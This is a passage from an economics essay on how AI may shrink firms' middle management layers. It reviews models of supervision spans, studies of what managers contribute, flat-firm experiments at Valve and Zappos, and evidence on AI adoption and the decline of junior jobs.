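If AI kept reducing the time needed to supervise each person, spans could widen until a firm had almost no middle layer. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, shows how this changes if some supervision always needs a person. The share of a manager's time that each direct report takes is:

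*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/(1 + γ*K*)

Here *c*₀ is the share before AI, *K* is the firm's stock of AI and γ is how effectively AI reduces routine supervision. The floor, *f*, is the part AI can't remove. A manager can supervise at most 1/*c* people, so her span can approach but never exceed 1/*f*. In Garicano's model, by contrast, how much of the manager's time each worker takes depends on how many problems the worker refers upward.

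Suppose each person takes a fifth of a manager's time at first, so *c*₀ is 0.2 and the span is 5.

| γ*K* | Span if *f* = 0 | Span if *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 50 | 15.4 |
| 99 | 500 | 19.4 |
| Limit | none | 20 |

The floor represents important decisions that a firm can't easily test before committing. The hospital, for example, can't launch its billing system both with and without the missing feature to see which works better. If AI could test both versions in a realistic simulation, that decision would no longer be part of the floor.

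Only work that grows with the number of direct reports creates a ceiling on team size. A manager who spends one day a week on the budget, whatever the size of her team, has a fifth less time to supervise. If *f* is 0.05, her maximum span falls from 20 to 16, but if *f* is zero, her span still has no limit. A good test of Farach's theory would be whether the time managers spend on decisions about each person stays the same after AI takes over routine supervision.

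Even with a floor, the middle layer can shrink drastically. The table applies different spans to the firm with 4,096 line workers, rounding up at each level.

| | First-line managers | Managers between them and the top |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI (span of 5) | 820 | 206 |
| At the limit, if *f* = 0.15 (span of 6.7) | 615 | 110 |
| At the limit, if *f* = 0.05 (span of 20) | 205 | 11 |

With *f* at 0.15, AI removes only a quarter of the supervision each person needs, yet the firm loses nearly half of its middle managers. With *f* at 0.05, about 5% of middle managers remain, compared with 25% of first-line managers. More middle managers would remain if supervising managers involved more decisions that only a person could make. But even if AI raised first-line spans to 20 and saved no time higher up, the firm would need only 52 middle managers, because there would be fewer first-line managers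 to supervise.

Farach assumes the floors rather than estimating them. He cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues in which AI models chose between possible directions for software and research projects. The models were right 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21% of the time when it would emerge only after much more work. This suggests that some decisions are hard for AI now, but they may not stay hard. In the same research, advice from earlier attempts raised the success rate on a set of tasks from 15% to 34%. The benchmark didn't measure how much of a manager's time such decisions take, or whether managers make them better than AI does.

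### What happens to managers' pay

Farach's results on pay depend on three assumptions. First, the firm has a fixed group of managers and doesn't hire or promote any. Second, the size of each manager's team is proportional to the number of people she can supervise, and workers are equally good, on average, in every team. Third, managers receive a fixed share of what their teams produce.

Under these assumptions, pay gaps between managers depend on differences in their spans. If one manager's floor is 0.05 and another's is 0.10, their spans approach 20 and 10. Farach uses 0.65 for labour's share of output, so the first manager eventually earns 2 to the power of 0.65 times as much as the second, or about 57% more. How strongly AI favours skilled managers affects how quickly the gap reaches its final size, but not how large it becomes.

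If every manager has the same floor and AI helps the more skilled ones more, pay gaps appear and then close as everyone approaches the same maximum span. Without a floor, the gaps keep growing. An earlier version of the paper suggested that a floor would make no qualitative difference, but Farach corrected this in September 2026.

Inequality also overshoots its final level if managers with lower floors always approach their maximum spans faster than those with higher floors. In one illustration with 20 managers, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything, rises from 0 to 0.279 and later falls towards 0.228. A researcher who measured pay halfway through the change could therefore overestimate the lasting effect.

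The model gives little support to the idea that the gains go to the people above and below the middle. In a simulation without floors, the average manager's pay rises from 1.8 to 5.4 times the average worker's as AI spreads, although this follows partly from the assumed sharing rule. But the model keeps the group of managers fixed, so these figures describe only the pay of managers who keep their jobs. A firm could remove most of its middle layer and still pay the few remaining managers very well.

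## What middle managers do besides passing on information

After software takes over passing on information, a manager still has to motivate and train people, find them suitable work, settle their disputes and answer for the results. A firm gains by cutting her job only if this remaining work is worth less than her pay, or if somebody else can do it. Economists have measured the value of some of this work by following workers as they change managers.

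### Motivating and training

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) studies employees of a large service company who handled customer transactions on a computer system that timed each one, so supervisors didn't have to ask how much anyone had done. The exact work is confidential, but the paper compares it to jobs such as grading exams on a screen.

The data cover 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses between 2006 and 2010. The average worker changed bosses almost five times in about a year of recorded days, so the researchers could compare the same person's speed under different bosses. Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile of quality with one at the 90th raised the output of a nine-person team by slightly more than hiring a tenth worker would have. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave.

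These bosses mainly taught and motivated workers, and mostly did not hire them or assign their tasks. Lazear and colleagues could not separate the effects of teaching from those of motivation. Only about a quarter of the difference between a good boss and a bad one remained a year after a worker had moved on.

A boss's value compared with having no boss at all is harder to estimate, because every team had one. The researchers assumed that a boss at the 10th percentile adds as much as a worker at the 90th percentile produces, since firms tend to promote good workers. On that assumption, the average boss adds about 18 transactions an hour to the team's total, or 1.75 times what the average worker handles. According to the company, bosses earned 1.5 to 2 times as much as workers, so bosses were roughly worth their pay.

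The company may still have had more bosses than it needed. The researchers estimated that a boss's total contribution grows with the size of her team raised to the power of 0.7, because some of her teaching reaches everyone at once. By that formula, two bosses with nine workers each would together add 36 transactions an hour, while one boss with all 18 workers would add about 29. Removing a boss would therefore lose the company seven transactions an hour, less than a single worker handles, and save at least one and a half times a worker's pay. This calculation applies the formula to teams twice the usual size and ignores any extra resignations. Still, it shows that managers can be valuable even when a firm has more of them than it needs.

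AI could take over some of the teaching. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* cites research in which generative AI made customer-support staff more productive, especially the less experienced ones. But good bosses helped the strongest workers slightly more than the rest, so the two kinds of help may differ.

### Keeping people

Output is hard to count in more skilled work, so *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards* (Hoffman and Tadelis, 2021) uses employees' opinions of their managers instead. A large technology firm asked its staff every year whether their manager was trustworthy, coached them well and so on, and more than 95% replied.

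In the 2018 version of the paper, Hoffman and Tadelis estimated that replacing a manager at the 10th percentile of these ratings with one at the 90th would reduce staff turnover by 60%. For example, if 20% of a team left each year under the lower-rated manager, 8% would leave under the higher-rated one. The effect was strong even among the people the firm most wanted to keep.

Employees who are unhappy for some other reason might rate their manager badly and also resign. To deal with this, the researchers looked at employees who joined partway through the period and used ratings their managers had received before those employees arrived. They also followed managers who moved to another location or function. Both approaches supported the conclusion that good managers reduce turnover.

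Employees of highly rated managers were more likely to stay, but they did not consistently get better performance reviews, faster pay growth or more promotions. AI could remind a manager that she hasn't spoken to someone for a month or help her word difficult feedback, but a reminder can't make employees trust her, which is what they were rating.

### Matching people to jobs

In *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, Minni (2025) found longer-lasting effects at a consumer goods company operating in more than 100 countries, using about ten years of data on over 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers. She classified about a quarter of the managers as "high-flyers" because they had first become managers at a young age. Becoming a manager early suggested that the company thought highly of them, and this measure didn't depend on how their later teams performed.

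The company regularly rotated managers between teams to develop the managers' own careers. Minni compared teams that went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with teams that went from one ordinary manager to another. Both kinds of team had to adjust to a new manager, so the comparison isolates the effect of getting a better one.

Seven years later, workers who had gained a high-flyer manager had made 40% more sideways moves within the company, such as from customer service to logistics, and earned 13% more. Minni calculates that these moves explain 64% of the extra pay. Among field sales staff, performance was 0.347 standard deviations higher after three years, enough to move a median salesperson to about the 64th percentile.

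Minni argues that these managers mainly helped people find work that suited them. If they had mostly taught people to do their existing jobs better, fewer people should have moved to different jobs. Workers who later went from a high-flyer to an ordinary manager also kept their gains. If the high-flyers had mostly motivated or monitored people, the gains should have faded once they were no longer in charge, as much of the benefit did in the company that Lazear and colleagues studied.

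Managers made a difference even though software can list vacancies and compare them with people's skills, and the company already had an online platform for internal moves. The high-flyers spent 19% more time than other managers in one-to-one meetings with their staff, and their effect was stronger when they worked in the same office as their staff. This suggests that they relied on soft information, such as an offhand remark that someone was bored with customer service. They were more likely to be strong in strategy and developing talent than in project management, so the results are better evidence about department managers than about project managers.

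The results also don't show that a company needs a large middle layer. Minni compares better managers with ordinary ones, not with having no manager. She suggests that one spell under a high-flyer may be enough for each worker, in which case a company could rotate a few excellent managers among many teams.

### Settling conflicts and answering for decisions

Nobody has measured the value of authority in the same way, but Luis Garicano makes a detailed case for it in *The task is not the job*, published in his newsletter, Silicon Continent. He argues that organisations need managers because the people in them want different things. Marketing wants more advertising, the lawyers want more procedures and finance wants to spend less, so somebody has to decide whose request to refuse.

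No contract or plan covers every case. A building contract might require completion in March, but it won't settle who goes first if the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Economists use the term "residual decision rights" for the authority to decide matters that nobody specified in advance.

AI could notice the clash a week early, estimate what each delay would cost and propose an order of work. Garicano objects that a good proposal lacks the authority of a decision. People often share what they know only with someone they trust. In the hospital project, the supplier might tell the project manager privately that it could deliver a week earlier if the hospital waived a penalty. A manager can also lose her job or face a lawsuit if a decision turns out badly. People more readily accept a decision they dislike when someone accountable for it has given them a fair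 hearing.

This is a good argument for having a person in charge, but it doesn't show that the person has to be in the middle layer. The hospital needs somebody with the authority to launch without a feature, and the department head already has that authority. If AI prepared the options, she might need only half an hour to settle a dispute that took the project manager most of Wednesday. How many of these decisions could move to department heads depends on how many one person can handle, a limit that Farach's model represents as a floor on supervision.

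Garicano accepts that AI could acquire authority in principle, but notes that the company registers, professional licences and courts that make human managers accountable took centuries to develop, and AI has no equivalents. A firm might not have to wait for such institutions. It could let software settle small matters, such as which team uses the test system on Tuesday, and make one executive answerable for all the software's decisions. Whether employees would accept this probably depends on how easily they could appeal to her.

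### Firms that tried to do without managers

Valve, which makes video games and runs the online game shop Steam, is the best-known company without formal managers. Its *Handbook for New Employees* (2012) told new recruits that nobody reported to anybody else and that they would choose all their own projects. Their desks had wheels so they could move to whichever project they joined.

Valve removed managers' formal authority but kept much of their coordinating work, including relaying information. It kept lists of current projects but told recruits that the best way to find out what was going on was to ask people. Projects also tended to acquire a lead, whom the handbook describes as "primarily a clearinghouse of information". In PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell on the merits of not hiring managers*, Valve's co-founder said that some employees were "group contributors", who gave up some of their own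 productivity to make others more productive.

Jeri Ellsworth, a hardware engineer who had left Valve, said the structure probably worked with about 20 people but broke down at around 300. She also said the company had a hidden layer of powerful management, GamesIndustry.biz reported. Robin Walker, a designer who stayed, said staff had been wrong to assume they would be happiest on the projects they preferred, according to Kotaku Australia. With too many projects under way, they agreed as a group, without a manager imposing the decision, to work together on a large one, even if it wasn't their first choice.

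Valve would almost certainly have released more games under a conventional structure, though not necessarily better ones, according to a journalist's sources quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve's unusual corporate structure causes its problems, report suggests*. Valve could afford to release fewer because, unlike most firms, it had income from Steam whether or not it finished a game.

The online shoe retailer Zappos adopted holacracy, a system that spreads authority among groups called circles. In March 2015 its chief executive, Tony Hsieh, told employees to commit to the system or leave with a payment, and 18% took the payment, according to Quartz. Fortune reported that 29% of the staff left over roughly a year. Since the company was paying people to leave, that figure is a poor measure of how employees felt about working without managers.

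Fortune (2016) described complaints from Zappos employees, who had no titles or promotions and therefore no clear grounds for asking for a raise. Some became reluctant to take on extra work. They also spent much of their time in meetings, because being accountable to everyone took more discussion than answering to one boss. Zappos later brought back managers but kept the circles.

Two famous companies are a small sample, and both had unusual founders. *The myth of the flat start-up* (Lee, 2022) examined many game start-ups. Those with flatter hierarchies made more novel games but did worse commercially. Lee attributes the weaker commercial performance to a few managers having to direct too many people, while the people below them got into power struggles or kept exploring ideas without finishing anything. Adding a few levels of management helped start-ups make money and survive, though it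 may have made them slightly less creative.

Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that successful firms that start flat usually begin adding managers at about 20 or 30 employees. This is close to the size at which Ellsworth thought Valve's structure worked. But founders choose their own structures, so some of the difference between flat and taller firms could come from the founders. For example, a founder who cares more about original games than profit may also dislike hierarchy.

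Advocates of replacing managers with AI can reply that these firms lacked technology that could coordinate the work, which is a fairly convincing explanation for some of the problems. An AI system that read every team's messages could have told Valve's recruits what was under way and spared Zappos's staff some meetings. It would have helped less with disputes over pay, hidden power or which projects to drop, because the people involved disagreed about what should happen and did not merely lack information.

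The experiments at Valve and Zappos can't test the reply because they came before modern language models. The research on tracking software and Copilot comes closer, but it covered conventional firms and open-source projects, not companies without managers. Block, which plans to organise its staff into three kinds of role, could provide a case. A better test would be to repeat Lee's comparison on start-ups founded since 2023 and check whether flat firms that use AI to coordinate still do worse commercially.

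### Messy jobs and unbundling

Garicano argues that many jobs in law, accounting, project management and marketing are "messy", meaning that they depend on relationships with other people and combine tasks that are hard to separate. He was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks in these jobs within 12 to 18 months.

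Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person* gives the example of a head of engineering at a factory. Even if AI could do most of her individual tasks, it couldn't walk around the factory and persuade a reluctant manager to redesign a production process. A consultant who only makes slides is easier to replace because the job involves no work of this kind.

*The task is not the job* gives unpredictability as another reason to keep tasks together. A customer may call about a simple bug that turns out to be a serious problem with the account. If a firm can't tell in advance which calls will become difficult, it has to keep handing them back and forth between AI and people. A manager at a Chinese customer-service firm that had used AI for two years told Garicano's co-author that this switching would cost too much. Much of a project manager's work is unpredictable in the same way,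 since a routine call may reveal a crisis that is only days away.

Garicano also compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks. In 2013, researchers gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of being automated, but the United States still has 1.6 million of them. Official forecasters expect their numbers to grow and the number of clerks to fall. Both groups work with ledgers, but an accountant also interprets the law for her client and takes legal responsibility for the audit she signs.

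His example of travel agents is less reassuring. Online booking took over the simple part of their work, and the agents who remained moved into planning expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, but employment is more than 60% below its peak. If project managers followed the same path, the job would still exist and pay well, but most of the positions would disappear.

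The main counter-argument is that firms can unbundle jobs, redesigning them to separate their tasks. The notes on Garicano's talk, Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), describe unbundling as a greater threat to workers than automation itself. If coordination becomes cheap, firms can give most of a job to AI and leave a "shell" that many people could do, which drives down pay. This is a particular problem for coordination roles, because the technology that does their work also makes it easier to split up jobs, including their own.

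*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* shows why the effect could go either way. In its model, a person's hourly pay covers the skills for every task in her job, including skills she isn't using at the moment. Broad jobs are therefore expensive, but narrow jobs require people to hand work to each other.

Suppose a hospital needs ten hours of negotiation a week, which takes skills that cost $60 an hour, and ten hours of progress tracking, which takes skills that cost $20 an hour. One person who does both earns $80 an hour, or $1,600 for the 20 hours. Two specialists cost $800, plus $400 for hand-offs, for a total of $1,200. If AI does the tracking, someone has to spend two hours checking its work, which takes skills that cost $10 an hour.

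| | One broad job | Two narrow jobs, with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| AI does the tracking | $840 | $1,020 |
| AI also cuts the cost of hand-offs to $100 | $840 | $720 |

Before AI, the hospital prefers two specialists. Once AI does the tracking, the hospital prefers one broad job, because checking the AI's tracking takes little time or skill. If AI also makes it easy for one person to pick up where another left off, the hospital splits the work again. Even when the hospital prefers the broad job, it pays for 12 hours of work instead of 20, so the person who tracked progress may lose their job. The negotiator's job also becomes messier.

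In Gans's model, the effect of automation on a job also depends on how the technology is designed. Automation tends to split a job when the machine has a standard interface that anyone can use, but it can broaden the job when operating the machine requires knowledge the worker already has. A tool that works only if the project manager explains which engineer is always late would help her keep her job, but one that learns this from old messages would not.

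The work that AI does not take over may also become more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a manager who spends less time on scheduling and so can concentrate on a difficult negotiation. If the negotiation limited the project's success, the whole project improves. Whether the firm then employs more or fewer managers depends on how much extra work the lower costs and better results attract.

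*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* provides some early data from the freelance market by comparing Upwork advertisements that involve AI with those that don't. The AI-related ones list slightly more tasks on average and combine tasks that clients seldom requested together before generative AI. Their fixed budgets are also about 52% higher than those of other projects in the same category and month. This fits the idea that AI broadens jobs, but freelance projects are already separate from a firm's permanent jobs and rarely include authority over its staff. Garicano admits that there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

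### New work for managers

Managers may also have more to do because of AI. In 2026, LeadDev surveyed 600 engineering leaders, just over half of whom were engineering managers or managers of managers. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly's report on the survey, 63% said their area of responsibility had grown in the previous year, 60% were communicating more with staff, customers and others, and 29% had more people reporting to them.

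It is hard to tell how much of this comes from AI itself, because managers' responsibilities also widen when a company dismisses a third of them and gives their teams to the rest. The survey shows that the remaining managers are busy, which can be true even as the middle layer shrinks. It doesn't separate time spent checking AI's work from time spent managing larger teams.

Checking appears to be becoming a larger part of some jobs. Earlier Upwork research found growing demand for freelancers who supervise, review and correct AI output. Companies could give this work to managers, but also to the engineer or lawyer who knows the subject. The hospital's project manager could check an AI-written status report, for example, but probably not the code for transferring patient accounts.

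Consultants disagree about how many people it will take to supervise AI. In *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025), Nick South of Boston Consulting Group said the layer of people who direct work will need to be bigger than it is today, while Rob Levin of McKinsey said two or three people could manage 50 to 100 AI agents at one client. Both could be right if firms use enough agents. At two supervisors for every 50 agents, a firm running 10,000 agents would need 400 supervisors.

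Managers also seem to affect how much their staff gain from AI. O'Reilly cites Microsoft's 2026 *Work Trend Index*, in which employees whose managers actively used AI reported 17 points more value from it and 30 points more trust in AI agents. Among the most advanced users, 83% had a manager who set quality standards for AI work, compared with 57% of other users.

Microsoft sells AI to businesses. The employees reported both their manager's behaviour and their own results. Someone who enjoys using AI may notice and appreciate a manager who does too, and a team that is already good at it may have persuaded its manager to start. To find out whether managers cause the gains, a company could train a randomly chosen group of them to use AI and compare their teams' output with that of the other managers' teams.

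Even if managers do cause them, the need might be temporary. Staff who are learning to use AI agents may want someone to set standards and encourage them to experiment, but need less help once they are used to the tools. O'Reilly's article acknowledges that the manager's role could shrink at that point.

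## Who has lost work in firms that adopted AI

Studies that mostly use data from before ChatGPT link a firm's adoption of AI to a smaller middle layer, while newer studies link adoption of generative AI to fewer junior jobs. Both findings could be right, partly because the researchers define "junior" differently.

### A smaller share of managers

*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,218 US public firms between 2010 and 2018. Firms rarely publish what they spend on AI, so the researchers counted employees with AI skills. To identify these skills, they searched 180 million job advertisements for skills that tend to appear alongside terms such as "machine learning". For example, 96.5% of advertisements that asked for experience with recurrent neural networks, a type of AI model, also mentioned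 AI or one of its main branches, compared with 0.3% of those that asked for Microsoft Office.

The researchers then searched for these skills in online résumés covering 42% of US employment in 2010 and 63% in 2018. The résumés also showed each person's seniority. Nearly 70% of employees managed nobody, about 20% were team leads or middle managers, and 11% ran departments or whole companies.

Firms that invested more in AI shifted towards non-managers. When the share of AI-skilled workers grew by an extra standard deviation, the share of non-managers rose by 1.6 percentage points more than at other firms. The shares of middle managers and senior managers each fell by 0.8 points relative to other firms. One standard deviation is only a quarter of a percentage point, or five extra AI specialists in a firm of 2,000 people.

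However, the middle layer was growing in most of these firms. Middle managers' share of staff rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points over the eight years, while senior managers' share fell by 4.5 points. AI may have slowed the middle layer's growth, since a firm with an extra standard deviation of AI growth would have seen its middle managers' share rise by about 3.5 points instead of 4.3.

As with tracking software, a lower share doesn't necessarily mean fewer managers. If middle managers fall from 20% of staff to 19.2%, a firm that grows by more than 4.2% still ends up with more of them. In earlier work, the same team found that firms that invested in AI increased their total employment.

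The "junior" category includes experienced specialists who don't manage anyone, and the extra employees in it were not mainly trainees. The share of staff without a college degree fell by 7.3 percentage points, and the firms asked for an extra half-year of education in their job advertisements. They seem to have added engineers and analysts faster than they added managers.

AI might not have caused this, since a fast-growing firm might hire AI specialists and other non-managers at the same time. But the results hardly changed when Babina and colleagues controlled for sales growth, and firms with few managers in 2010 were no more likely than others to invest in AI.

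The researchers also used firms' ties to universities with a long record of AI research. A firm that already employed many science and engineering graduates of these universities in 2010 could recruit AI specialists more easily when demand rose sharply, whether or not it wanted fewer managers. This approach also linked AI to a flatter structure. Graduates of these universities may still need less supervision for reasons unrelated to AI, although the researchers controlled for each university's ranking and its strength in computer science.

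### Fewer layers

Ewens and Giroud counted levels of hierarchy instead of managers. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they inferred the levels from job moves in the résumés of 7 million employees at more than 3,100 US public firms, from 2016 to 2023.

If many of a firm's analysts become associates but few associates become analysts, associates probably rank higher. If people move between two jobs about equally often in both directions, the jobs probably belong to the same layer. An algorithm starts with a rough ranking, swaps pairs of jobs and keeps each swap that doesn't reduce the number of moves that look like promotions. It then groups the jobs into layers, with the number of layers based on how uncertain each job's rank is. At the investment banks Jefferies and Lazard, which have well-known career ladders, the algorithm put the jobs in the right order.

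The method has two limitations that matter for the middle layer. In a firm with separate divisions, it covers only the largest group of connected jobs. It also can't distinguish between kinds of layer, so a firm that merged two grades of analyst would appear to lose a layer even if it kept every manager.

Ewens and Giroud examined how the number of layers in each of 1,491 firms changed over time as the share of its job advertisements involving AI changed. Assuming that the share is measured from 0 to 1, a rise of one percentage point was associated with about 0.6% fewer layers. At that rate, the share would have to rise by about 17 points for a firm with ten layers to lose one.

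All four of their measures of AI adoption were associated with fewer layers, but each result was significant only at the 10% level. If AI had no connection with layers, chance would still produce a link this strong between 5% and 10% of the time. The agreement among the measures adds little evidence, because all four come from job advertisements. The measures also come from Babina and colleagues' research, so the two studies aren't fully independent evidence.

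What appears to be a later version of the paper covers 18.1 million employees at 3,454 firms, according to its abstract. Ewens and Giroud still find that firms flatten after they adopt AI, but they now estimate an average of six layers per firm, compared with ten in the earlier version. Such a large change suggests that their method is better for comparing firms than for counting their layers. They also report that firms under greater competitive threat have flatter hierarchies. This could also explain the AI result, because a threatened firm might cut a layer and invest in AI for the same reason.

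### Fewer junior jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI affects junior workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other occupations after generative AI became widespread. The estimate accounts for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a hiring freeze.

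The employment gap for young workers had reached 19% by June 2026, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. This figure uses a different measure from the earlier one, so the six-point difference between them overstates the increase. On the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points in about a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) introduced a dashboard that tracks the gap monthly.

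Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If both groups start at 100, they end at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of the 19% gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs rather than from the loss of more exposed ones.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, gives customer service representatives as an example of an exposed occupation in which employment fell among young workers but held steady or grew among older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares.

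They also found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A project manager uses both kinds. A trainee could learn how to format a status report from a manual, but would need experience to know which supplier will agree to a private compromise.

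Payroll records don't show whether an employer uses AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) therefore searched almost 200 million job advertisements for roles that involved introducing generative AI into a firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in their data had advertised at least one such role. The researchers classed these firms as adopters and followed their staff through LinkedIn profiles.

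Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms, according to the May 2026 version of the paper. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. Among juniors at adopters, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed.

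Job advertisements changed in a similar way. Tasks that AI could do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior posts, but not for senior posts. The result for junior posts alone was only marginally significant, though the difference between junior and senior posts was somewhat clearer. The researchers found no sign that junior posts had taken over tasks from senior ones, as might happen if AI made juniors more capable.

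Most of the decline came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter, on average, than the comparison with other firms would predict. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a fall of about 80%, but they seem to measure it against the average for all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. The average adopter hired around 15 juniors per quarter, so the reduction was closer to 25%.

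Departures among juniors already at these firms fell by about one person a quarter, so the typical person who lost out was a graduate who didn't get an offer, much like the would-be secretaries who never found a post after offices computerised. Unlike announced layoffs of managers, these losses don't make the news, because the firms never advertise the vacancies.

### Other explanations and smaller effects

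The fall in junior employment began early in 2023, only a few months after ChatGPT came out, when AI could hardly have taken over much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were anticipating automation. If dismissing people is expensive, a firm that expects to automate a job in two years may prefer not to fill it now. They can't test this directly. If they are right, and firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover.

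The timing also fits explanations that have nothing to do with AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared juniors with seniors within the same firm and allowed for trends in each industry. They also found that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021. This makes interest rates a less likely explanation, although the later rise was much larger than any change in those years.

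Remote work is another possible explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) consider it alongside AI as an influence on early-career hiring. AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, and new graduates may learn less when they rarely sit near their colleagues. If firms hired fewer graduates for that reason, a study that ignored remote work could wrongly attribute the drop to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists after allowing for remote work and interest rates, and also when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

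They acknowledge what they can't explain. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in a firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they now depend more on the exact method. This is a serious weakness because the original 13% figure relied on this kind of adjustment.

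Several other studies find little or no effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite work by Bharat Chandar, who also co-wrote the payroll study. He found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in a national household survey. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to employment records and found no effect on earnings or hours. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes research on unemployment by Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Of their five measures of AI exposure, three showed no detectable difference between more and less exposed workers, and two showed a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

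Such results are compatible with a large effect on a small group. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation and their employment is 19% lower than it would have been, total employment in the occupation is only 1.5% lower. Unemployment figures would show even less of the effect, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop isn't counted as unemployed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread job losses across the economy.

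Other evidence also supports an effect on young workers, though sometimes a smaller one. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite Swedish research in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 5.5% in occupations highly exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones at the same employers. Employment of workers over 50 rose slightly. They also cite Simon (2025), who found that entry-level job advertisements in the United States had fallen by more than 35% since January 2023. An occupation with 10 points more exposure to AI had 11% less demand for entry-level staff and 7% more for senior staff.

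### How both findings can be true

The four main studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| | Years | How the researchers identify AI | What became smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | 2010–2018 | Employees with AI skills | Managers' share of staff, relative to other firms |
| Ewens and Giroud | 2016–2023 | AI in job advertisements | Number of layers |
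| Hosseini and Lichtinger | 2015–2025 | Advertisements for people to introduce generative AI | Number of entry-level and junior staff, relative to other firms |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2022–2026 | How exposed each occupation is to AI | Number of workers aged 22 to 25, relative to less exposed occupations |

In the 2010s, a firm that wanted AI usually needed specialists to build systems that predicted things such as how much stock a shop would sell. Better predictions could help staff make decisions without asking a manager, as happens in a knowledge hierarchy when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. The generative AI that followed can write and debug code or review documents, tasks that firms often give to new graduates.

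The two studies cover largely different firms as well as different years. Babina and colleagues left out the information and professional services sectors because many firms there produce AI, but more than half of Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters belong to those two sectors.

The definition of "junior" may matter most. Babina and colleagues put everyone who manages nobody in the lowest group. Hosseini and Lichtinger use seven ranks, counting only the bottom two as junior and starting the senior group at associates, who rank just below managers. An experienced engineer who manages nobody could therefore be junior in the first study and senior in the second.

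An invented firm shows how this could produce both results.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 300 | 270 |
| Experienced staff who manage nobody | 400 | 460 |
| Middle managers | 200 | 200 |
| Senior managers | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,030 |

The firm has as many managers as before, and trainees are the only group that shrank. Under Babina and colleagues' definition, junior staff rise from 70% to 70.9% of the total and middle managers fall from 20% to 19.4%, so the firm counts as flatter. Under a definition like Hosseini and Lichtinger's, junior employment falls by 10% and senior employment rises by almost 9%, so the firm counts as having shifted from junior to senior staff.

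The studies also measure AI in different ways, which can give conflicting results. A firm that buys a ready-made AI system may never advertise for a specialist, so Hosseini and Lichtinger would class it as a non-adopter. They note that this probably makes their estimate too small, because some firms in the comparison group also use AI. Measures of exposure, by contrast, don't show whether a firm uses AI.

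Differences in staff turnover explain part of the pattern. At the average adopter, new hires each quarter equal nearly 7% of junior staff but less than 5% of senior staff. If such a firm cut hiring at both levels by 25% for six quarters, junior employment would end up about 10% lower than otherwise and senior employment about 7% lower. A general hiring slowdown therefore reduces junior employment faster, even if the firm isn't targeting juniors. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found no slowdown in senior employment, so turnover can't be the whole explanation.

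Another reason, in Xu and colleagues' model, is that firms still need experienced people to solve hard problems and check AI's work. But this applies to experts of all kinds, not only managers.

### What the figures leave out about the middle layer

Stable senior employment is weak evidence that middle managers are safe. If middle managers made up a fifth of Hosseini and Lichtinger's senior group and a firm cut one in ten of those managers, senior employment would fall by only 2%, and a few extra senior engineers would offset the loss. The age groups in the payroll data also mix managers with other workers, because a 45-year-old may be a department manager or a specialist with no staff.

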